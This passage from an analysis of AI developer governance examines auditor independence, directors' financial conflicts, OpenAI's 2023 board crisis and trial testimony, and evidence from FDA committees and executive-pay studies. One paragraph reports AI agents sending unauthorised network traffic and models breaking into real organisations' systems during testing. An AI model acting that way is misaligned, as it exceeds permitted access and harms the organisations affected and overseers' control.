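The state can fail as well. Fried and Reiter think governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, and that attorneys general may lack the will, means or political influence to enforce a charity's mission. Regulators also need people who understand the models, and the developers can pay those people more. So governments are likely to rely on inspectors and auditors who work for someone else.

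### Who picks and pays the checkers

Several outside checks introduced in 2026 could make directors' decisions easier to judge. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

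The committee would have the same kind of people as the board, with the same stakes or lack of them. The auditor might add more, but presumably each company would choose and pay its own. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and American law responds by requiring a listed company's auditor to be hired and paid by a committee of independent directors instead of by managers. If AI developers copied this, managers could not dismiss an auditor who found a problem. But the auditor would answer to the outside directors, so a board that wanted a reassuring report could still look for a firm likely to write one.

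*What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns that self-regulation can weaken political support for legislation because it looks like accountability. If that happened here, the voluntary accord could leave boards with less outside supervision than they would have had without it.

Anthropic separately promised that month to give outside evaluators permanent access to its work on the same terms as employees, and OpenAI followed, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator who works inside the company could see problems months before they reached a report for the board. This matters because employees sometimes miss them. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from its AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records only after OpenAI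 had disclosed the incident, and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

But the companies invited these evaluators, and it is unclear who will choose and pay them in the long run. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether outside checkers are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it", even when they work in its building. An evaluator who depends on the developer for both income and access has a reason to soften bad news. If a foundation or government paid the evaluator instead, the developer could still withdraw access.

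Evaluators also cannot stop a release. They can warn the directors, who can ignore them. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as being able to detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop it and reverse it, and having something to lose by failing to do so. Embedded evaluators would meet at most the first two conditions. A warning on record might still change how directors behave, because after a disaster they could not claim that nobody had told them.

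Illinois has gone further than the accord by legally requiring audits of AI developers, so a board subject to the law cannot drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient. But requiring an audit does not make the auditor independent. If the developer selects and pays the auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the client to a more lenient one. A state could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a charge on all developers. Auditors would then not need to please the developers they audit, though developers would still have good reason to lobby the officials who assign the auditors.

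## Whether a financial stake changes decisions about safety

An auditor who depends on a developer for fees and a director whose wealth depends on the developer's share price both have a reason to be lenient, but they won't necessarily act on it. In 2026 several OpenAI insiders testified under oath about their finances and motives. Researchers have also measured how financial interests relate to product safety and to votes on drugs in other industries.

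### Five conflicts of an employee-director

A founder or executive who sits on an AI developer's board usually has several conflicts at once:

- The director's shares gain value if a release succeeds, while much of the harm from a failure falls on other people.
- The director's salary, title and future work depend on the company's growth. A vote to hold back a model may delay a project that the director leads.
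- The director may have to judge his or her own work. If a head of research hears that a model is unsafe, the news may also mean that his or her team built it badly.
- The director works for the chief executive but also supervises the chief executive. Someone who votes against the boss and loses may soon need another job.
- The director's colleagues own shares too. A delay could lower the price they get in a tender offer, and the director has to face them at work the next day.

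Giving up shares removes only the conflict over a director's own wealth. Altman held no OpenAI shares directly in 2023, but he still had a career there, his own decisions to defend and colleagues with shares to sell. Recusal also does little to help, because conflicts over career and colleagues arise in almost every important decision. An employee-director can withdraw from a vote on his or her own pay, but one who withdrew whenever those other conflicts arose would rarely vote on anything important.

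Employees can also depend on the boss for part of their pay, as well as for their job. Mint reported that, according to an email disclosed in court, part of Greg Brockman's early pay at OpenAI was equity from Altman's family office. By 2023 Brockman chaired the board, so he was responsible for supervising Altman.

### Greg Brockman's notes about money

Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 4 May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had never invested his own money in it (Newsday, 2026). The stake was about 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The lawsuit accused Brockman and Altman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves.

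Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, relied heavily on Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit structure, and Musk wanted to control it. Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him, according to Fortune (2026).

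Brockman told the court that his compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), he said he received his stake in 2018, years before ChatGPT, when nothing suggested that OpenAI would make money. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he described the billion-dollar note as an expression of frustration rather than a plan.

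The note and the testimony could both be sincere, since people can believe in a mission and also wonder how rich it will make them. The note is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while he helped decide OpenAI's structure. It's much weaker evidence about safety, because the choice was about who would control and fund OpenAI, and he wrote the note before he had a stake to protect. Molo also asked why Brockman had not donated most of his fortune to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Keeping $29 billion suggests that he values the money or what he could do with it, but doesn't show whether he would approve a dangerous release to keep it.

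Drew, a reporter at The Information, wrote that Molo had also questioned Brockman about his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Those stakes are easier to deal with because they matter only in particular deals. A director can withdraw from the votes on those deals, and Delaware's definition of a material interest can cover stakes of this kind.

### Ilya Sutskever's vote and his change of mind

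In November 2023, Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, voted to dismiss the chief executive, on whom investors thought the company's value depended. *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (Babu, 2026) reports his testimony that his stake was worth about $7 billion. His vote is hard to explain if directors simply act to protect the value of their shares.

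Nobody has disclosed what Sutskever's shares were worth at the time of that vote. When Molo asked him in a deposition in October 2025, his lawyer told him not to give a figure. His $7 billion stake was about 0.8% of OpenAI's valuation in 2026. In 2023, OpenAI was negotiating a share sale at a valuation of $86 billion, and 0.8% of that would have been about $700 million, though his percentage may have changed since then.

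According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo before the vote at the outside directors' request. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

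Sutskever's year of waiting illustrates the conflict of supervising one's own boss. He had a vote and, by his own account, serious doubts about the conduct of the chief executive, Altman, but he thought it pointless to act while Altman had enough friends on the board. An outside director with the same doubts might have waited for the same reason, but would not have had to keep working for Altman in the meantime.

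The memo also said that Altman had undermined Sutskever and set Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, against him. Sutskever therefore had a personal reason to want Altman gone as well as a financial reason to keep him. If an employee-director has competing interests like these, the size of their stake doesn't reliably predict how they will vote.

His vote is evidence that owning a large stake did not stop him from acting against the chief executive. It does not prove that he put his duty before a fortune. He testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, and if he foresaw no revolt, he may not have realised that he was putting his shares at risk.

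By Monday Sutskever had changed his mind and joined the staff's threat to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). At the trial he explained, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to Calcalist. In the deposition, Molo had asked him whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he was worried about losing his equity, and he said he was not.

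That answer does not settle whether Sutskever's shares influenced his decision to sign the letter on Monday. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to absorb OpenAI's staff, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. By Monday he knew that hundreds of colleagues were threatening to leave. If they did, his shares and the work of his career would lose most of their value. He also thought that destroying OpenAI in those circumstances would be inconsistent with its mission. Either concern would have led him to sign, and he may not know himself how much each contributed.

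Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo faced the same revolt as Sutskever but had no shares in OpenAI. They held out a day longer than he did before agreeing to a settlement, as one would expect if financial stakes matter. But Sutskever was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and whose friends were begging him to relent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of his shares from that of his job.

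He also had reasons to help OpenAI as a witness. He still owned the shares, he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and Musk wanted $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. He nevertheless told the court that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI. His criticism of Altman is therefore more credible than it would be from someone who stood to gain by it, but the same reasoning doesn't support his account of his own motives.

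### A verdict about the deadline for suing

By the time of the trial, Musk's lawsuit had shrunk from more than 20 claims to two: that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. In May 2026 a jury of nine unanimously found that he had sued after the legal deadline (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*). The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed both claims as "untimely" (quoted in Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*).

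The jurors heard three weeks of testimony and decided in less than two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because Musk had sued too late, neither they nor the judge had to decide whether Brockman's interests were improper or had influenced his actions, so the case neither cleared him nor found against him on those questions. Musk said he would appeal. Even if he had won, the court would have ruled on what happened to a charity's assets, not on whether people with shares release models too early.

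### Stock options and product recalls

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, used product recalls to study whether companies had more safety problems when they paid their chief executives largely in stock options. An option holder gains if the share price rises but loses no money however far it falls, so the researchers expected executives with many options to act boldly and check less.

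The study covered 386 chief executives of public companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, including makers of food, drugs and medical devices, between 2004 and 2011. The researchers calculated the proportion of each executive's pay that came from options over two years and compared it with recalls in the following year. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, explains that they counted recalls of products that could cause serious harm or death and of those that could cause temporary or reversible harm. Companies whose chief executives received a higher proportion of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and tended to have more of them.

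*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* relates violations of workplace rules to how much a chief executive's pay rises in value when the share price becomes more volatile. An increase of one standard deviation in this incentive, roughly the difference between an average chief executive and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The study also uses an accounting change that led companies to cut back on stock options. This is better evidence of cause than comparing companies alone, because firms that choose to pay in options may already be more willing to take risks.

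These effects are modest, and recalls are an imperfect measure of carelessness, because a careful company may recall a product at the first sign of trouble and a careless one can avoid a recall by concealing the fault. The finding would be misleading if executives with more stock options were quicker to withdraw products, although it's hard to see why they would be.

The results apply least well to the people with the most power at AI developers. Gilroy (2015), writing for the researchers' university, reported that founders who ran their companies were "more or less immune" to the effect of options. The effect was also weaker for long-serving chief executives. Morgenson suggests that such people own a lot of ordinary shares, which do lose value when things go wrong, and see their reputations as tied to the company's. That description fits Anthropic's founders. Options make up less than 1%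 of Dario Amodei's stake, so nearly all of it would fall with the share price.

But the founders in the study may have been protecting their companies rather than the public. Contaminated food or a faulty heart device usually costs its maker money, so a founder who protects the company also protects its customers. Founders could still be careless about harm that doesn't lower the share price, and a study of recalls would not show this.

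Hired executives who are paid mostly in options are more like the people whom Wowak and colleagues found to be affected. The study is a reason to prefer paying these executives in restricted stock, which can fall in value, though Gilroy notes that the researchers did not examine restricted stock.

### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The FDA also asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, often including whether to approve them. This is closer to a board's decision on a release, because each member must judge uncertain evidence of danger and then vote. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It compared members with financial ties to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, with those who had no ties to any company that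 the vote could affect.

She reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a member who votes for the sponsor half the time has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 multiplies those odds by 1.49, which raises the chance from 50% to about 60%. The last two columns of the table show the chances her ratios imply from two invented starting points.

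| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor, if 50% without ties | The same, if 70% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 73% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 78% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 92% |

In *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014), the difference in voting for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors was small enough to be chance (p = 0.48), but the other two differences were unlikely to be (p = 0.03 and p = 0.005). Members who owned part of the sponsor, and of no competitor, also voted in the sponsor's favour more often.

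Employee-directors resemble the members with exclusive ties, because most of their wealth and their whole career are in one company. Pham-Kanter suggested that experts with several ties might depend less on any single firm, but she also thought they might have more expertise or more scepticism to begin with, as Relias Media reported. The same caution applies to her main result. Companies invite experts who already like their products onto their advisory boards, so the very large ratio for members who sat on those boards may partly reflect whom the companies chose. In that case, making an expert give up the seat would not change the vote.

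Later work by economists found more mixed results. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. With a broader measure, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Expertise predicted votes better than money did.

Cooper and Golec also studied a change in the law that in effect excluded members with conflicts of interest. They report that the average member's expertise fell sharply and that votes for approval rose. This complicates the case for making AI boards safer by removing everyone with a stake. If the most knowledgeable people have financial ties and are better at spotting flaws in a company's evidence, excluding them could lead to more approvals. An AI developer could reduce this problem by letting people with stakes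 advise the board without voting, as long as the voting directors understood the advice.

How much a bias of the size Pham-Kanter found would matter depends on how many directors share it. On the FDA's committees, about 13% of the members at a typical meeting had a conflict. Suppose that a board of seven votes on a release, that each director decides independently, and that an unbiased director is equally likely to vote either way. If no director is biased, the release passes half the time. If one director has a 60% chance of voting for it, it passes 53% of the time, and if all seven do, 71%. Real votes are not independent, because directors talk to one another, but a bias that barely matters when one expert among many has it can change many decisions when nearly all of them do.

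The stakes also differ greatly in size. An expert on a drug committee has a career and savings elsewhere, while an employee-director may have billions of dollars in the company whose product is under review. The larger interest might cause more bias, or it might not, since an extra billion may mean little to someone who already has thirty billion. The committees also only advise the FDA, and their members presumably expect its staff to correct mistakes. An AI developer's board makes the final decision, which could make its members more careful or could just remove a check on them.

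### Staff who gave up equity to speak

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in the spring of 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned through their work. Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported on the terms that May, and Altman apologised for them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise, so Kokotajlo kept his equity.

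NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. People who quit ordinarily lose their unvested equity, but he left about two months before the company's stock-market listing, from which colleagues who stayed could expect to profit.

The two men show that people with a stake don't always protect it, but they are weaker evidence about the people who remain. If the employees who worry most about safety are also the most likely to leave, each departure makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, and the company chooses its next executives and employee-directors from that staff. A developer could therefore become more biased even if nobody changes their mind.

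Unlike Kokotajlo's choice, OpenAI's exit terms suggest that a financial stake can change what people do. Whoever drafted them presumably believed that most people would stay silent rather than lose their equity. Nobody can count how many did, because anyone who kept the agreement would not have said so. This matters for boards as well as the public, because former employees can tell outside directors things that current managers would rather keep from them, and some may not risk their savings to do it.

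AI employees have signed letters supporting caution as well as their employer's survival. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for means to slow the development of AI. Many of them presumably held shares or options in companies that would grow more slowly if anyone used those means. Less than three years earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter in support of the company's survival, which also protected the value of their shares.

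The people who signed the July 2026 letter risked less money than Kokotajlo did, though. They asked for the means to slow AI development, and asking doesn't slow it by itself. If every developer slowed down together, none would lose customers to a rival, so the signatories' shares might lose less value than if their employer paused alone. The letter is evidence that many people with a financial stake are worried about safety and willing to say so, but a director who votes to delay a profitable model while competitors go ahead faces a much more expensive choice.

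### What a direct test would need

The best evidence would be a record of how directors with different stakes voted on the same releases and what each believed about the risk. AI developers do not publish such votes. Even if they did, there would be few boards and few close decisions to compare, and a release that turned out well could still have been reckless.

For now, Pham-Kanter's study is the strongest evidence that a stake can bias a vote on safety, but Cooper and Golec's results are a serious reason to doubt how general the effect is. The research on options makes it plausible that pay affects caution, though more for hired executives than for founders. The testimony about Brockman and Sutskever shows how conflicts arise at an AI developer, but doesn't establish that any conflict changed a decision about a model. Together, this evidence justifies expecting some bias towards release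 in directors with large stakes, but not assuming that the bias is large or that every such director has it.

The size of the bias matters because, in the threshold model, a mildly biased insider who knew the risks did better than an ignorant outsider, while a strongly biased one did worse. A developer cannot tell from a drug committee's odds ratio how biased its own directors are. It could learn more by asking staff for private estimates of a new model's risk and comparing the answers of those with large and small holdings. Lower estimates from staff with the largest holdings might still reflect greater knowledge rather than bias, since these staff have usually been there longest.

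## Whether directors without shares are independent and informed

Giving safety decisions to directors who own no shares would avoid any bias that comes from a large stake. But these directors may have other reasons to want the company to grow or its chief executive to stay, and they may not know enough to disagree with the people who built the model. OpenAI is the best company for studying both problems, because so many of its directors and executives have testified about them.

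### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman works for OpenAI, so he is not an outside director, but his case is a good test of whether a person without shares has no financial interest. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. OpenAI paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024, according to Mint. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged the Senate testimony because Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest. Altman acknowledged that he had one through an investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Tech Brew.

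His interests outside OpenAI are worth far more than his salary. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) described a document Molo showed in court, listing Altman's investments in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. At the end of 2025 they included $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

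The hardest questions concern Helion. Altman owns about a third of the company and chaired its board while working to secure energy for OpenAI. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's directors to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement on future electricity supplies in 2024. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Under that definition, a director can suggest a deal and recommend it to colleagues, and still count as recused if he steps aside when they vote.

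This may well satisfy Delaware law, which protects a deal if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it. But some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt they lacked those facts. Mint reported that they thought he had disclosed too little about his startup investments for them to tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The board that replaced them created an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stronger policy, but never published the policy's details.

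In 2026 Altman asked OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion, according to people who spoke to the reporters anonymously. The proposed price valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, and would have made Altman's one-third stake worth over $10 billion on paper. OpenAI refused, which is the best evidence that someone there could turn him down. It did agree to a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035. Helion then cited the contract to other investors while seeking money at a $15 billion valuation, which would still have nearly tripled the value of Altman's stake.

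Some of OpenAI's staff had doubts about Helion's technology, and some avoided the online discussion of the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. A conflict of interest can therefore deprive a company of honest advice even if the person with the conflict withdraws from the vote.

Altman took a larger part in OpenAI's talks with Reddit over a content deal worth $200 million. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, the year of the deal, though he had sold them by the end of 2025. He testified that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the dispute behind the deal, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", though most people would expect a recusal to include staying out of the negotiations.

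Others have made more serious allegations. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents, and a committee of the House of Representatives requested records on conflicts, with Helion as its main example. Neither request is a finding of wrongdoing. The jury in Musk's case did not rule on the deals either, because it decided only that he had sued too late.

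### When owning no shares makes a conflict worse

Suppose OpenAI pays a supplier $300 million more than its product is worth. A director who owns a third of the supplier gains about $100 million. If the same director also owned 5% of OpenAI, he or she would lose $15 million on that side of the deal. With a fraction h of the supplier and a fraction s of the developer, the director's gain from an overpayment T is:

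(h − s)T

The gain is largest when s is zero. OpenAI shares would have given Altman a small financial reason to bargain harder with Helion, but he held none. Boards of listed companies commonly address this problem by barring top executives from taking large stakes in other ventures and paying them in the company's own shares, but OpenAI's board did neither for Altman.

Shares in the developer would also give a director a reason to approve a risky release, so paying Altman in stock would have reduced one conflict of interest but added another. A director who is meant to protect the public should not own shares in the developer or its suppliers.

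Suppliers can also gain when an AI developer grows quickly. Helion is worth more if AI companies need more electricity, and a six-month pause in training new models would reduce that need. Altman can withdraw from a vote on Helion's contract, but as chief executive he cannot withdraw from every decision that affects how fast the company grows. Nobody has shown that Helion influenced any of his decisions about safety.

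### Outside directors with AI businesses of their own

Three outside directors of OpenAI have run or founded AI businesses. Adam D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora, which owns Poe, an app that lets people use chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Users could also build their own chatbots on Poe. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a similar feature for ChatGPT. After the dismissal, some commentators suggested that D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman to protect Poe.

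The theory that D'Angelo acted for Quora's benefit rests on timing alone. His job at Quora was public knowledge, and Quora's product Poe depended partly on OpenAI's models, so a collapse at OpenAI would have hurt Poe too. Three directors with no interest in Poe voted the same way. According to messages that GeekWire reported, Altman proposed D'Angelo for the new board, which would have been strange if he thought D'Angelo had just tried to destroy OpenAI to help Quora. It is not publicly known whether D'Angelo ever withdrew from discussions about products that competed with Poe.

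Reid Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts between OpenAI and the companies he invested in. He had co-founded Inflection AI, another chatbot developer, in 2022, and he invested in AI startups through the venture firm Greylock. Resigning is the most complete form of recusal, but it also changes the balance of a board. Hoffman was one of three directors who left that year. If all three had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four votes against Altman would not have been a majority.

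Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since November 2023, is also the co-founder and chief executive of Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents to other companies. Sierra uses OpenAI's models but also competes with OpenAI, which sells tools that businesses can use to build their own agents. Taylor's position at Sierra is public, but OpenAI has not published its policy on conflicts, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions he has to sit out. He can easily withdraw from a vote on what OpenAI charges Sierra, but it is harder to say whether he should withdraw from a vote on delaying a model that Sierra wants to build on, because thousands of OpenAI's other customers could want to build on it too.

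These interests differ from a stake in OpenAI. A company that buys models from several developers wants them to be cheap and capable, and it can switch to Anthropic's if OpenAI delays a release. Its chief executive may therefore lose less from a cautious decision than an OpenAI shareholder would. The bigger difficulty is that people who understand AI well enough to supervise a developer often earn their living from AI. A rule that excluded everyone whose business depends on AI would leave academics, retired executives and people from other industries, few of whom have built systems like those they would have to judge.

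### Directors who join after the chief executive

A director with no shares and no business ties may still feel indebted to the person who brought them onto the board. Shareholders have the legal right to elect directors, but the chief executive usually influences who is nominated, and shareholders nearly always approve the nominees.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested whether this matters, using data on large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. They called directors "co-opted" if they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted, and 35% were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office.

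Chief executives with more co-opted boards were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. A rise of one standard deviation in the co-opted share weakened the link between poor performance and job loss by about two-thirds. These chief executives were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to results, and their companies invested more in physical assets.

The share of directors who met the usual definition of independence explained little of this. Independent directors were associated with strong supervision if they had joined before the chief executive and weak supervision if they had joined after. A board could therefore fully meet a stock exchange's independence rule and still rarely challenge the chief executive.

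Successful chief executives may keep their jobs longer, and so see more new directors arrive, for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Coles and colleagues tested for this by removing the part of co-option that a chief executive's time in office could explain. They also looked at companies that had to appoint more independent directors when the exchanges changed their rules in 2002, because those companies gained co-opted directors regardless of how well the chief executive had done. The results were broadly the same. However, the measure of dismissal is rough, since it counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out.

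Companies that appointed new independent directors to satisfy the rule change also gave sitting chief executives new directors to influence. The number of co-opted directors at American companies has risen since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

Later research is divided, according to *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted boards with more innovation, because managers who do not fear for their jobs are freer to try things that may fail. That may be good for shareholders, but at an AI developer a failed experiment can hurt people outside the company, and a chief executive who expects to keep the job after a failure has less reason to prevent one.

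The measure fits OpenAI's history fairly well. Altman became chief executive in 2019. In November 2023, Helen Toner was the only one of the other five directors who had joined since then, so about 17% of the six-member board was co-opted. By March 2024, five of the seven directors (71%) had joined since 2019. The 2023 board dismissed Altman, and the 2024 board expressed full confidence in him. But Toner voted to dismiss him, so when a director joined does not reliably predict how they will vote.

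### Whether Altman chose OpenAI's board

Directors who join after the chief executive are not necessarily chosen by him, but Gioino (2026), in a *Harvard Law* article about Fried's criticism of OpenAI, wrote that Altman had selected the current board himself. If he did, the directors' independence would depend largely on their willingness to disappoint him.

The messages that GeekWire described give some support to this claim. During the negotiations in November 2023, Altman proposed to Microsoft's leaders a board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was "too risky a proposition". Altman seemed to agree, but replied that he would accept Summers because he wanted to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could accept this too. His reply suggests that he was agreeing to a compromise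 rather than filling the board with friends.

The company's directors describe it differently. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. The two also said that Altman had been highly forthcoming with them. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of how he treated the previous board, because a chief executive whom one board has just dismissed for a lack of candour has every reason to be candid with the next.

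The old directors appointed the new ones, but only people whom Altman would accept could end the crisis. He testified that he would return only if the old board left and its replacement was "stable" and "would work with me". This effectively gave him a veto, which is less power than choosing the directors himself but enough to exclude anyone likely to dismiss him again.

Altman's influence over the present board is less direct. Summers resigned in November 2025, so only two of the three people in that proposal remain. The board itself chose later directors, but Altman has been a member since March 2024, so he helps choose the people who supervise him. When Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself, Altman answered, "I have no current plans to do so", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). The other directors can outvote him.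 On this evidence, the claim that he selected the board is too strong, but the board is less independent of him than the one that dismissed him.

### What the 2023 board did not know

Even independent directors cannot act on a danger they don't know about. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner said in 2024 that the directors had not been told in advance. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell* (Hetzner, 2024) reports an interview in which she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated the claim under oath two years later, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

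Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, similarly testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But Toner had given the same account long before the trial.

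In Altman's defence, releasing ChatGPT did not look like a momentous decision at the time. OpenAI presented it as a free research preview, it resembled models the company was already selling, and few people expected it to become so popular. An executive could have thought in good faith that it did not need the board's attention. But the board would still have depended on the executive to decide which products were important enough for it to hear about, and in this case the executive would have been badly wrong.

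Toner's wider complaint was that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. She said he had an innocent-sounding explanation each time the directors raised a concern. They could rarely disprove these explanations individually, so it took them a long time to see a pattern. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), she told the court that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, and that it resulted from a pattern concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

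Altman denied this. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also doubted that the board had given its full reason for dismissing him. A law firm reviewed the dismissal, but OpenAI's published summary of the review did not explain what had caused the loss of trust (Fortune, 2024).

The two sides disagree more about Altman's intentions than about what the directors knew. Directors who first hear of a product launch on social media are uninformed, whether the chief executive hid it or forgot to mention it.

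### A disputed safety clearance

Mira Murati's testimony concerns a safety decision more directly. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), which relied on reporting by The Verge. She said the lawyers had not done so. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

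Altman replied in general terms. He told Molo that he disagreed with the former colleagues, including Murati, who had testified that he lied to or misled them. Murati now runs a competing company, and two people can misunderstand each other about what lawyers think without either of them lying. Her testimony is evidence that Altman told her something false, but weaker evidence that he knew it was false.

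The episode also shows how little an outside director may know about such a decision. Murati was the chief technology officer and worked with the people involved, but an outside director would probably not have known that a model was due for review, let alone that anyone had claimed an exemption. The directors would have learned of it only if Altman, Murati or one of the lawyers had chosen to tell them.

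### When outside directors improve a company

If outside directors know so little, adding more of them could make a company worse. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested this on companies that had to add outside directors under the new American rules of the early 2000s. Studying a legal requirement largely avoids a problem that can make comparisons of voluntarily chosen boards misleading, which is that a struggling company may appoint more outsiders in response to its troubles.

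One study found that the effect of adding outside directors depended on how hard it was for them to learn about the company. Company performance improved when the information was easy to get and worsened when it was hard to get. Earlier studies may have found no consistent effect because the gains and losses cancelled out.

In their 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues estimated how hard it was to get information about each company. They counted the stock analysts who followed it, and measured how far the analysts' earnings forecasts missed the true figure and how much the forecasts differed from one another. If many analysts make accurate and similar forecasts, an outside director can presumably learn about the company without much trouble.

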